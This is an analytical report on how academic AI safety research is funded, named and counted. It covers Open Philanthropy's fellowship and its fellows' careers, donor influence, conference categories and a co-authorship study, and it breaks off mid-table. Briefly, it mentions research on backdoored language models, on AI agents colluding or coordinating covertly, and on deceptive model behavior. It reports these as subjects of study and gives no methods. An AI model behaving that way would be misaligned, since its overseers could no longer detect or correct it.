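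Prizes for finished papers, such as those at the Center for AI Safety's 2022 workshop, were the only form of funding for academic safety research that required a paper. Grantmakers probably had little need to require publication, because academics already need publications for their careers. Conference acceptance also depends partly on luck, so a funder that required it would sometimes penalize good work.

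### Do a few donors set the agenda?

Critics of these funders argue that a small group of wealthy people has too much say over what counts as AI safety. In 2022 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on bias in AI, wrote in *Wired* that donors linked to effective altruism were promoting their own version of AI safety and neglecting harms that were already happening. In 2023 the *Washington Post* reported that the same donors were paying to get students at Stanford and other elite universities interested in AI catastrophes.

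Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the AI safety community's epistemic culture, its shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argued that online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize contests spread the community's ideas and reinforce one another. On this view, a grant also gives credibility to the assumptions of the people who awarded it.

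Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe a close relationship between the field and its major donors, and repeat a criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". They point out that some of the feared events may only happen in the future, which limits useful feedback on strategy. A funder could therefore have the wrong priorities for years without knowing it.

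Money for safety research comes largely from one funder, Coefficient Giving. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that it provided about $400 million of the roughly $550 million that the listed funders gave in 2025. Its share could fall to a little over half this year as others expand. The totals are rough and may count some money twice, but Coefficient Giving is almost certainly the dominant funder.

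The 2015 grants show how a donor can affect individual decisions. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, sat on the review panel and supported advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believed that none of the ten would have advanced without him. GiveWell also disclosed ties between the funder and some applicants. One applicant was a paid adviser and a friend of several staff members, and five had worked for or been associated with the Future of Humanity Institute, where a GiveWell staff member was a research associate.

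Open Philanthropy replied at the time that the panel had judged proposals on their quality, without unduly favoring either mainstream academics or existing safety researchers. The panel rejected at least four of the proposals Amodei had supported. A decade later, Open Philanthropy said its list of research areas was biased toward topics its evaluators knew and was not meant to identify the most important ones. In a separate call on AI governance, Coefficient Giving said it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. But it excluded governance work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks, so applicants could disagree about the answers more easily than about which questions mattered.

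These replies do not refute the main criticism, because a funder that reviews every proposal fairly still decides which subjects are eligible. But Open Philanthropy's worry about relabeled projects suggests that some academics take the money and continue with their own agenda instead of adopting the funder's. This may reassure critics who want academics to stay independent, but it means the donor is paying for research that would have happened anyway.

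Public money can help by letting people other than the private donors choose the grants. At the NSF, the donors could observe the reviews but had no vote, and their employees could not take part in proposals. NSF officials made the awards with advice from outside experts. By contrast, a typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigates it. Coefficient Giving approved the money for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after their first conversation. Quick decisions are useful to a funder who thinks transformative AI may be only a few years away, but they leave little time for outside criticism.

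Private funders also have some influence over government programs. The NSF's call reflected what the agency called its "joint goals" with donors. Years earlier, an NSF official had contacted Russell, partly because of an open letter organized by the Future of Life Institute. Russell then argued that an NSF program should include language similar to that in the institute's own call, according to Open Philanthropy. In Britain, OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic and Microsoft also contributed. An expert panel assessed the full applications, but the rules also allowed each funder to score them by its own criteria. This may give AI companies a say in research on the safety of their own products, though there is no public evidence that they used it to block a project.

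Public support has also been less steady than private money. The last deadline for the NSF program was in January 2024, and the agency has since archived the call. When Britain's AI Security Institute announced its 60 grants in February 2026, it said applications for another round would open that summer. It now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, more than 17 times what the NSF had planned to spend over two years.

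## What did doctoral fellowships pay for, and where did the recipients go?

Doctoral students paid from a professor's grant usually work on that professor's project. A fellowship pays students directly, which gives them more say in what they study. The best-known fellowship connected with AI safety was Open Philanthropy's, which committed about $9 million to 41 students between 2018 and 2022. Several of them became leading safety researchers. The fellowship probably redirected fewer careers than their success suggests, because it chose students who were already doing very well and often already worked on safety.

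### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Fellows received a stipend of $40,000 a year, $10,000 a year for research costs, and their tuition and fees. According to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), the payments ran from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the doctorate. A new student could therefore get $250,000 plus tuition and fees, while a fifth-year student got one year of funding. Students in any country could apply, and fellows could work on any topic within AI.

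Daniel Dewey, who had made growing the field a goal in 2017, handled the first four classes of fellows, with Catherine Olsson's help in 2020. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* gives the criteria as academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term impacts of AI central to one's research. Fellows had a "broad mandate" to work out for themselves which research would be most valuable. Open Philanthropy wanted them to form a community and planned gatherings once or twice a year.

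| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Estimated cost over five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | More than 180 | 7 | $1,245,000 (or $1,135,000) |
| 2019 | More than 175 | 8 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | More than 380 | 10 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 5 (or 4) | $1,300,000 (or $1,000,000) |
| 2022 | Not published | 11 | $1,840,000 |

The totals for 2018 and 2021 are uncertain. The lower figure for 2018 comes from *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, published by Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. The University of Oxford's *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow* also put the 2018 total at about $1.1 million, so the higher figure is probably a later revision for tuition and exchange rates. For 2021, Open Philanthropy announced four fellows and $1 million but printed profiles of five. Good Ventures lists five fellows and $1.3 million, which fits the profiles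 better.

Using the higher figures, the average fellow cost about $220,000, slightly less than the $250,000 the Center for AI Safety assumed in its model for a funded doctoral student. The 2022 average appears lower, at $167,000, because the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five of that year's fellows, according to Open Philanthropy.

The first four classes took fewer than 3% of applicants. In 2021, about one in 80 got a place.

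### Who was chosen?

Many of the fellows were already accomplished researchers when they were chosen. Four of the 15 in the first two classes had won or shared a best-paper award at NeurIPS or ICML. One of them, Noam Brown, had built the first AI system to beat top professionals at no-limit poker. Another, Chris Maddison, was a founding member of the DeepMind project that produced AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. More than half of the 41 fellows were at Berkeley (12) or Stanford (11), where machine learning students almost always have a salary.

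Few of the early fellows described their work as safety research. The 2018 class included Aditi Raghunathan, who wanted to make systems provably reliable; Felix Berkenkamp, who worked on robots that learn without doing damage; and Jon Gauthier, who modeled how people acquire language. According to Open Philanthropy, Aidan Gomez, a 2019 fellow, was looking for ways to scale neural networks "towards trillions of parameters", which is clearly capabilities research.

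Only three of the 30 profiles in the first four classes use the word "align" or a form of it, compared with seven of the eleven in 2022. One of those seven, though, is about aligning machine reasoning with human reasoning. Part of the increase may reflect the term's growing popularity. Part of it probably comes from the Future of Life Institute, which requires its fellows to work on existential safety and was paying half the cost of four of the seven fellowships.

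In 2018 Open Philanthropy also gave about $159,000 in scholarships to two AI researchers outside the fellowship, as part of an effort to support "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers". This was a narrower criterion than the fellowship's, for which Open Philanthropy asked only that applicants be interested in the long-term effects of AI.

### Did the fellowship end?

Open Philanthropy's fellowship seems to have ended with the 2022 class. Its grants list has five classes and none after that year, and the organization does not seem to have announced an end or given a reason.

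Staffing may have been one reason. Dewey had left by May 2021, and Open Philanthropy later gave him $175,000 for his own work on alignment and field-building, including guides for junior researchers. But the fellowship continued for at least one more round, which Asya Bergal advertised in October 2021. For a time after November 2022, Open Philanthropy had only one person working mainly on grants for technical research, so it may have lacked the staff to read several hundred applications a year.

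Another possible reason is that the funder had come to prefer more targeted grants. In 2023, Coefficient Giving closed a different program, a two-year award that let people early in their careers choose their own projects. Its *The Century Fellowship* explains that staff had concluded that shorter grants, or grants tied to specific activities, made more sense in almost all cases. The same reasoning would count against five years of funding with a broad mandate, but Coefficient Giving did not publicly apply it to the AI fellowship.

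The same funder, Coefficient Giving, still supports doctoral students. Its *Career development and transition funding* covers graduate study for people who want to reduce global catastrophic risks, and takes applications all year. The main difference from the old AI fellowship is that Coefficient Giving may now reject promising applicants who have equivalent support elsewhere, because it wants to pay only where its money would make a difference. By contrast, Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, told students who already had funding that they were welcome to apply if the program's mission and community appealed to them.

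### Where the fellows went

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a follow-up study of its fellows. The table covers all seven fellows from 2018 and eight of the better-known later ones. They took up the listed posts after selection, and some have probably moved since.

| Fellow | Class | Interest when chosen | Later post | Later work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aditi Raghunathan | 2018 | Provably reliable systems | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon | Robustness |
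| Felix Berkenkamp | 2018 | Safe learning for robots | Research scientist, Bosch | Safe exploration |
| Ruth Fong | 2018 | What neural networks represent internally | Teaching post, Princeton | Explaining vision models |
| Chris Maddison | 2018 | Tools for inference and optimization | Assistant professor, Toronto | AI for medicine and biology |
| Jon Gauthier | 2018 | How people understand language | Postdoc, UC San Francisco | Language and the brain |
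| Michael Janner | 2018 | Flexible problem-solving | Researcher, OpenAI | Language models, ChatGPT |
| Noam Brown | 2018 | Strategic reasoning | Researcher, OpenAI | Reasoning models |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Scaling neural networks | Co-founder, Cohere | Commercial language models |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2020 | Unfamiliar conditions, human values | Director, Center for AI Safety | Safety research and field-building |
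| Ethan Perez | 2020 | Answering questions that people cannot | Researcher, Anthropic | Safety of language models |
| Peter Henderson | 2020 | Robust decisions, AI and law | Assistant professor, Princeton | AI law, policy and safety |
| Collin Burns | 2021 | Trustworthy and aligned systems | Researcher, OpenAI | Supervising stronger models |
| Jesse Mu | 2021 | Interpretability through language | Researcher, Anthropic | Safety of language models |
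| Adam Gleave | 2022 | Robustness, learning values | Co-founder, FAR.AI | Safety research and field-building |
| Zhijing Jin | 2022 | Robust and aligned language models | Assistant professor, Toronto | Safety of language models |

Of these 15, five took university teaching or faculty posts and one a postdoc. Six joined or founded AI companies, one went to an engineering company's research lab, and two founded safety nonprofits. About ten still worked on safety, as the Center for AI Safety broadly defines it. The table includes the eight later fellows partly because they are well known, some of them for safety research, so these shares should not be applied to all 41 fellows.

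The 2018 class is a fairer sample because it is complete. Three of its seven members were already working on reliability, safe learning or the inner workings of neural networks when Dewey chose them, and all three continued. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* describes Raghunathan's current subject as robust systems with guarantees for use in the real world, very close to her 2018 topic. Bosch's *Our People* lists safe exploration among Berkenkamp's research fields.

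None of the other four seems to have moved into safety. Maddison wants to learn from scarce data and build large models for medicine and biology. Gauthier uses computational models to explain brain activity. Janner listed large-scale language modeling, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT. These short descriptions may leave out side projects, but if the fellowship was meant to draw talented outsiders into safety, the first class includes no clear example.

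Hendrycks was the most important recipient for the campaigns. He was a second-year student when Open Philanthropy chose him in 2020, and he held the fellowship while he wrote "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety". His supervisors were Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt, and Steinhardt co-wrote the paper. Within two years of the fellowship, Hendrycks was running the Center for AI Safety.

Other fellows went on to do safety research at companies. Perez and Mu co-wrote Anthropic's 2024 paper on language models with planted backdoors. Burns led a 2023 OpenAI study on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one.

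Recipients who stay in academia can train more researchers, as Malik's students did in computer vision. Maddison was already co-supervising a student in Toronto, Dami Choi, when Open Philanthropy made Choi a fellow in 2020. Jin now leads a lab, and the Future of Life Institute lists eleven of the lab's papers among the results of the institute's own program. Two appeared at NeurIPS, and most of the others appeared at language-processing conferences or workshops, including two at the 2025 SoLaR workshop.

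A fellow who becomes a professor still needs money for students, so the same funder may continue to support their work. Open Philanthropy gave Carnegie Mellon $343,235 over three years for Raghunathan's research on adversarial examples, after an earlier grant in 2021. These later grants make it hard to say how much of her lab's output to credit to the original fellowship.

### Fellowships with stricter terms

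The nearest equivalent is the Future of Life Institute's program, named after Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* offers five years of tuition, $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and a $10,000 fund for research expenses. The institute also refunds shortlisted applicants' application fees for up to five doctoral programs.

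These fellows have to work on existential safety, which the institute defines as research on how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, or technical work that could help prevent one. Stopping self-driving cars from crashing does not qualify unless it is part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk, so Berkenkamp's work on robots might not have qualified. Applicants also need an adviser who will support the research, according to *Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI*, a forum announcement. An interested student in a department with no sympathetic professor therefore cannot qualify, which is another instance of Dewey's chicken-and-egg problem.

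The institute also has an unusual rule that new fellows must agree to give half of their gross pay to charity if they join certain companies within two years of finishing. These are companies racing to build AGI and not pushing for strong, binding regulation, and the institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The rule applies even to fellows who join those companies' safety teams, because the institute considers such a move "a net negative for humanity". By this standard, Perez, Mu and Burns would count as failures, although many other funders would put them among the fellowship's best results. Even a complete table of recipients' careers could therefore not show whether a program worked unless people first agreed on which jobs count as good outcomes.

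The program has shrunk, listing eight fellows from 2022, three from 2023, and two each from 2024 and 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships* says the institute will take no applications in fall 2026 while it reassesses the program's direction, and gives no date for resuming. The pause also covers the institute's postdoctoral awards and a doctoral fellowship on US-China AI governance.

The Cooperative AI Foundation started a doctoral fellowship in 2025. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems and people can work together and how groups of AI systems might go wrong, for instance by colluding. The foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 14 fellows chosen from 240 applications, 35% more than the year before. One fellow will look for the computations inside models that let agents coordinate covertly. Another will plant decoy agents among real ones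 to see which try to collude.

The Cooperative AI Foundation now spreads its money more thinly. In its first call, it offered up to $40,000 a year plus tuition for the whole doctorate, as long as the student kept working on cooperative AI. In the second, it reserved living expenses for "a number of exceptional candidates" and set a limit of three years. The others get the program's other benefits but no stipend. In both rounds it topped up existing stipends, so a student who already had $30,000 a year could get at most $10,000 more. Topping up stipends is a cheap way to get funded students to work on a topic, and it suits a foundation that cares more about what students research than about whether they can afford to study.

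In December 2023, OpenAI offered graduate students one-year fellowships of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. The fellowships were part of a $10 million program on controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team behind the program in May 2024. One year is long enough to write a paper or two but not to finish a doctorate, so students needed other funding for the remaining years.

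| Program | Recipients | Money for each student | Required topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2018–2022 | 41 | $50,000 a year plus tuition, to the end of the fifth year | Any within AI |
| Buterin PhD Fellowship, 2022–2025 | 15 | $40,000 a year plus tuition for five years, and $10,000 for expenses | AI existential safety |
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship, from 2025 | 14 in 2026 | For some, up to $40,000 a year for three years | Cooperative AI |
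| OpenAI's student grants, 2023 | Unclear | $150,000 for one year | Control of systems smarter than people |

The British government pays for doctoral training centers instead of individual fellowships. A center admits a group of students each year, teaches them together and finds them supervisors. King's College London and Imperial College London opened one in safe and trusted AI in 2019, and the University of York opened one on the safety of autonomous systems in 2024. Much of their research grew out of software verification and safety engineering and had little connection to the campaigns. A center has a more lasting effect on a university than a fellowship does, because its courses and supervisors remain after the students graduate.

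### Why careers do not prove impact

A funder that picks one applicant in 40 for academic excellence should expect most of its fellows to do well whatever it pays them. Brown had already beaten the poker professionals. Gleave was in the fifth year of his doctorate when he became a fellow and, according to his profile, was already investigating whether programs with superhuman skill at a narrow task can be made to fail. The Go paper that ICML accepted in 2023 was on that subject, so the fellowship may have helped him finish it but cannot have given him the idea.

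Many fellows also had other money. Clare Lyle was a Rhodes scholar, Lydia T. Liu had a fellowship from Microsoft, Raghunathan won one from Google, and Maddison worked as a research scientist at DeepMind. Hendrycks's papers from the time credit an NSF fellowship alongside Open Philanthropy's. In such cases, a new award partly replaces another funder's money, which that funder can then spend on another student who may have no interest in safety.

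The award can still help a student who already has funding, because it can free them from duties they may otherwise have, such as teaching or working on whatever an adviser's grant covers. Coefficient Giving accepts restrictions like these as a reason to fund someone. It also quotes Cecil Abungu, a doctoral student in law and AI at Cambridge, who would probably have had to take on other work to pay for the degree. Abungu's case is better evidence that the funding made a difference than a list of fellows' jobs would be, although funders naturally quote their most grateful recipients.

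A better test would compare fellows with applicants who reached the final round but narrowly missed a place. The two groups would be about equally able and interested in the subject, so any later difference between them would be more likely to come from the fellowship. The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren made a similar comparison in 2011 for postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health. They found that an award led to about one extra publication over five years, an increase of roughly 20%. Comparing winners with scientists in general would show a much larger gap.

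Suppose that 60% of the 41 fellows worked on safety five years later, and 50% of an equal number of near misses did too. The fellowship would appear to have produced about 25 safety researchers if only the fellows were counted, but about four, at roughly $2 million each, if they were compared with the near misses. The near misses' other outcomes would also be useful. If most of them finished their doctorates with other funding, the fellowship did little to increase the supply of researchers. If they left for capabilities work more often than the fellows did, it may have done more good than the first comparison suggests.

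Open Philanthropy presumably has the records for this study, since it received more than 1,100 applications in the first four rounds alone. The main difficulty is the small number of fellows. With 41 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points, and the study could reliably detect only effects of about 30 points or more. Some near misses may also have received other grants from Open Philanthropy, which would make the fellowship look less useful than it was.

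An average is also a poor measure of rare successes. If Hendrycks had needed the fellowship to write the 2021 list and start the Center for AI Safety, that alone might justify the $9 million to anyone who values the center's work. But he would probably have written something like the list anyway, because he had published on robustness and helped organize a workshop on it in 2019, he had NSF funding, and both of his supervisors worked on related problems.

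## Why does safety research go by several names in academia?

Safety research goes by several names because several groups of researchers had come to overlapping problems from different directions before the Center for AI Safety began its campaign, and most of them kept the names they already used. Raghunathan's research on adversarial examples, for instance, could fit a call for papers on ML safety, trustworthy machine learning or AI security. The name can affect who reviews a paper, which grants its author can apply for, and which community counts the work as its own.

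### Six overlapping names

The Center for AI Safety uses "ML safety" for its four areas of robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Hendrycks's 2021 paper defined it as research to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The term mostly excludes fairness, privacy, and work in philosophy or law. Using it suggests that a researcher works in machine learning and thinks of safety as an engineering problem.

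"AI safety" is an older term than "machine learning safety" and has no agreed scope. Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for accidents caused by poorly designed systems. Some people use it mainly for catastrophes that future systems might cause, and others for any harm from AI. It usually includes theory and governance as well as experiments. Because of its history, some academics will assume that anyone who uses it is worried about human extinction.

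"AI alignment" is narrower than "AI safety," although some people use it for the whole field. If a chatbot helps its user make a weapon, that is a failure of safety but arguably not of alignment, since the chatbot did what the user wanted.

"Trustworthy machine learning" refers to a set of good qualities, which the NeurIPS workshop *Algorithmic Fairness through the lens of Causality and Robustness* listed as including robustness, algorithmic fairness, interpretability and privacy. The name doesn't commit an author to any view about future AI, so it is probably the easiest of the six to use with a skeptical reviewer. "Responsible AI" covers nearly the same qualities. For example, ICML's *Socially Responsible Machine Learning* (2021) asked for models that are fair, robust, private, transparent and interpretable. But "responsible AI" puts more emphasis on the people and companies that build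 and use the systems.

"AI security" implies an attacker. The term comes from computer security, where researchers start by stating what an attacker wants, knows and can do. It therefore covers a lending model that somebody has sabotaged, but not one that is biased because of its training data.

The table gives a rough judgment of how researchers usually use the six names. "Deceptive behavior" here means a model misleading the people who oversee it.

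| Name | Adversarial robustness | Fairness | Interpretability | Deceptive behavior | Privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ML safety | Central | Marginal | Central | Central | Marginal |
| AI safety | Usually included | Disputed | Central | Central | Disputed |
| AI alignment | Sometimes | Rarely | Useful as a tool | Central | Rarely |
| Trustworthy machine learning | Central | Central | Central | A recent addition | Central |
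| Responsible AI | Usually included | Central | Central | Rarely | Central |
| AI security | Central | Excluded | Useful as a tool | Sometimes | Central, if someone is trying to get the data |

It also isn't clear which of these names cover which others. ResponsibleFM (2025), a workshop at NeurIPS 2025, listed safety as one of seven aspects of trustworthiness, alongside fairness and privacy. The broadest definition of AI safety instead includes fairness and privacy. The NeurIPS code of ethics (NeurIPS, 2026) lists the risk of "serious accidents" under security, although accidents were what Amodei and colleagues had meant by safety.

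### When did "safety" and "alignment" become conference categories?

"AI Safety" became a subject area at NeurIPS in 2020. The NeurIPS (2019) list of subject areas had neither safety nor alignment, and put fairness and privacy under "Applications", along with music modeling and robotics. NeurIPS (2020) moved fairness and privacy to a new heading, "Social Aspects of Machine Learning", and added AI safety. Hendrycks and his colleagues released their list of problems a year later, so it can't have caused the change.

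Later calls for papers continued to group safety with the same topics. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2021) listed AI safety, fairness, privacy and interpretability as examples of social aspects, and the 2022 call added human-AI interaction and ethics. The 2023 call shortened "AI safety" to "safety", and the 2024 call and NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2025* (2025) used the same wording.

| NeurIPS | Heading | Place of safety |
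| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Applications (for fairness and privacy) | Not listed |
| 2020 | Social Aspects of Machine Learning | One of three subject areas |
| 2021–2022 | Social Aspects of Machine Learning | First of the examples |
| 2023–2025 | Social and economic aspects of machine learning | Fifth of six examples |
| 2026 | Socio-technical aspects of AI | No examples given |

The 2026 call gives no examples for any of its socio-technical topics, so fairness and privacy disappeared along with safety. For that reason, I would not read the last two rows as a decline. None of these NeurIPS lists includes "alignment".

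The other two main conferences chose different words. ICML has used the heading "Trustworthy Machine Learning", and by 2024 its call for papers listed safety, fairness, privacy and robustness as examples. ICLR's submission form for 2024 had an area for "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy". For 2025 the organizers changed this to "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations", probably the first time one of the three conferences used "alignment" in the name of a subject area. By then, developers had been using preference training in commercial chatbots for nearly two years, and many authors who had no interest in existential risk called such work alignment.

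The general AI conference AAAI went further and opened a special track on safe and robust AI in 2023. It called the track "Safe, Robust and Responsible AI" the next year, and had one on AI alignment in 2025. A special track is better evidence of acceptance than an example in a list, because the organizers have to find people to run it and review for it. But three names in three years suggest that the organizers had not settled what the subject was.

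Security researchers, including Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, started a separate conference, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), which first met in February 2023. Like the fairness researchers' FAccT, it publishes peer-reviewed papers. Its title combines two of the six names and includes neither "safety" nor "alignment", although many of its subjects, such as attacks on models, are also part of ML safety.

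### Who reviews, who pays and who gets the credit?

In 2019 and 2020, authors submitting to NeurIPS had to choose one primary subject area and could add secondary ones. The program chairs used these areas to find suitable reviewers. If someone submits a paper on backdoors in language models, a reviewer from computer security will probably ask what the attacker can change and how much that would cost. A reviewer from alignment may ask whether a planted backdoor resembles anything a model would learn by itself. The paper could satisfy one reviewer but not the other.

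The 2020 list also put ML safety topics under other subject areas. "Adversarial Learning" and "Uncertainty Estimation" were under algorithms, and the visualization of neural networks was under deep learning. An author working on any of these could ignore the new AI safety area. This is one reason counts of safety papers depend so much on how safety is defined.

Names matter more directly for grants, because funders write them into their rules. The NSF's safety program excluded defenses against attackers, which the agency funds through its cybersecurity program. The Future of Life Institute's doctoral fellowships cover only "existential safety". A researcher who knows these rules can describe the same project in several ways, which helps explain why funders worry about relabeled work.

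Credit for research is harder to trace when communities claim the same topics. The call for papers for the 2018 FAT* conference covered model interpretability, user privacy and ways of explaining an algorithm's decisions. The Center for AI Safety later classified interpretability under monitoring, one of its categories of safety research. Both communities can reasonably count a good interpretability paper as their own, though its author may belong to neither.

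Some editors have avoided choosing a single name. The *Call for Papers* for a 2021 special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* invited work on "fairness and/or safety", including safe robot control, bias and adversarial examples.

### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

The organizers of a 2019 NeurIPS workshop observed that fairness, AI safety and AI ethics raise overlapping but distinct concerns that are hard to reconcile. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separate safety and ethics researchers also are. They use "alignment" to cover both safety and ethics, which gives the word yet another meaning.

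Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences: four in general AI, including the main three, five in language processing, and three that specialize in ethics, fairness or security. The 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML were not yet available. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove papers that were not about either subject. That left 6,442 papers. About 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9% both.

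They then classified each author by the keywords in all of that author's papers and drew a network linking coauthors. They used only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set, because the full network would have been too sparse to analyze. Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. I estimate from their percentages that random pairing would give about 51%.

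The 83.1% figure needs care because 51% of these authors were "mixed", with keywords from both sides. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety researcher were with another safety researcher, and that the equivalent for ethics was 68.2%. These three percentages are consistent only if every collaboration in the calculation was safety with safety (about 47%), ethics with ethics (36%) or one with the other (17%). So they must have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. If they left them out, the result covers only the half of the community least likely to work across the two fields. But a single keyword from the other side is enough to make an author mixed, so many mixed authors may not have worked across the fields in any real sense.

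A further problem is that co-authors share keywords because they share papers. Two students who wrote the same two papers would always get the same label, even if they had chosen each other at random. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions with shuffled author labels, but this does not remove the problem. Shuffling the papers' labels and then classifying the authors again would have been better.

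Roytburg and Miller also argue that a small number of people connect the two communities. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But with shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people have many co-authors. When they removed the 50 best-connected authors, the figure fell to 13.2%, close to the 14.1% with shuffled labels. These results are weak evidence that the link between safety and ethics is especially fragile.

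The most convincing result is more modest. A safety researcher can reach an average of 16.9% of ethics researchers within five co-author links, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. I think the separation is real but probably smaller than 83% suggests.

Roytburg and Miller trace the divide between AI safety and AI ethics researchers to two complaints. Ethics researchers say that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Safety researchers say that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague to change how anyone trains a model. Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks that test both fairness and resistance to jailbreaks, and joint conference tracks with reviewers from both sides. They presented the work at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists partly to unite the two communities,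 but they point out that even the conference's call for papers put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

### Should "AI safety" cover every harm from AI?

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the division is a mistake about what safety means. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI systems. Research on bias, breaches of privacy and misinformation would then belong to the field as fully as research on systems that escape human control.

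They think many safety researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but apply a narrower one in practice. One narrower version limits safety to catastrophes from future systems, and another limits it to the methods of safety engineering. As evidence of the first, they cite the emphasis in Hendrycks's 2021 paper on "long-tail risks", which they take to mean roughly catastrophic risks. This reading is a little unfair, since the paper's rare events included a stop sign printed on a shirt.

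Harding and Kirk-Giannini first argue that the broad definition better explains why existing safety research belongs together. Work on adversarial attacks, interpretability and human preferences mostly uses present systems and applies to many kinds of harm. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training data contained such things. Under a narrower definition, two teams could run nearly the same experiment, and only the team that mentioned future systems would count as doing safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping. The prizes for risk analyses at the 2022 NeurIPS workshop came close to paying researchers to mention future systems.

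The second, practical argument is that if the field covers every harm, researchers can choose the projects that prevent the most harm, while a narrower field excludes some of those projects in advance. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that research on social and catastrophic harms should appear at the same venues, that companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams, and that funders should support work that never mentions existential risk.

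The definition is less inclusive than it looks. It leaves out research on who has the right to exercise power through AI, on justice for people a system has already harmed, and on using AI to improve political representation, because none of this is mainly about preventing harm. It also depends on researchers' aims. Leech had counted academics whose work might help with long-term safety by accident, and the Safety Conception would exclude any of them who were not trying to reduce harm at all. A reviewer reading an anonymous paper can't easily tell whether the researchers had that aim.

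Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that defining the field broadly, as they do, would lead it to neglect catastrophes. They answer that work on preventing catastrophes would only lose its automatic priority. It would still come first if it reduced expected harm the most, and they argue that it should come first only in that case. They suspect that other work reduces expected harm more.

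I find this answer convincing for an ideal field but less so for a real one. Nobody can measure how much a project reduces the risk of an event that has never happened, whereas a drop in biased outputs is easy to report. Academics need results they can publish, so a field that covered every harm would probably drift toward present harms even if catastrophes mattered more. People who worry about existential risk therefore have a good reason to want a narrower term, because it protects a subject that would otherwise lose attention to present harms. A narrower term also makes it harder to claim growth by relabeling existing work. In Roytburg and Miller's data, counting all the ethics papers as safety would more than double the number of safety papers without anyone doing different research.

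The two sides may not need the same term for every purpose. A conference loses little by using a broad category, since reviewers still judge each paper separately. But a funder with a limited budget has to exclude some work, and "existential safety" gives applicants a more accurate idea of what it wants to fund than "AI safety" would.

### Britain drops "safety"

In February 2025, three months before Harding and Kirk-Giannini's paper, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Harding and Kirk-Giannini wanted nearly the opposite. In June the US government also dropped the word "safety", renaming its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

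The British institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, even though its new name suggests that it deals only with attackers and criminals. At NeurIPS that December, it co-hosted a social event called the "Agents Safety Panel" with the Center for AI Safety.

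## How much has safety research grown at the main machine learning conferences?

Safety papers made up 0.3% of main-track papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, according to the fullest count so far. In a broader count, the share of "responsible AI" papers at the same conferences hardly changed between 2019 and 2025. Both counts could be accurate, because they are based on different definitions of safety.

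### The count of 55,794 papers

In 2026 a group of researchers had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the title and abstract of every paper that the three main conferences had accepted since 2019. The model put each of the 55,794 papers into one of four classes:

- AI safety, which the researchers glossed as "frontier & misalignment"
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
- ethics and fairness
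- general capabilities

It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety, then gave each a topic and a score for how central safety was to the paper. Interpretability was the most common topic.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
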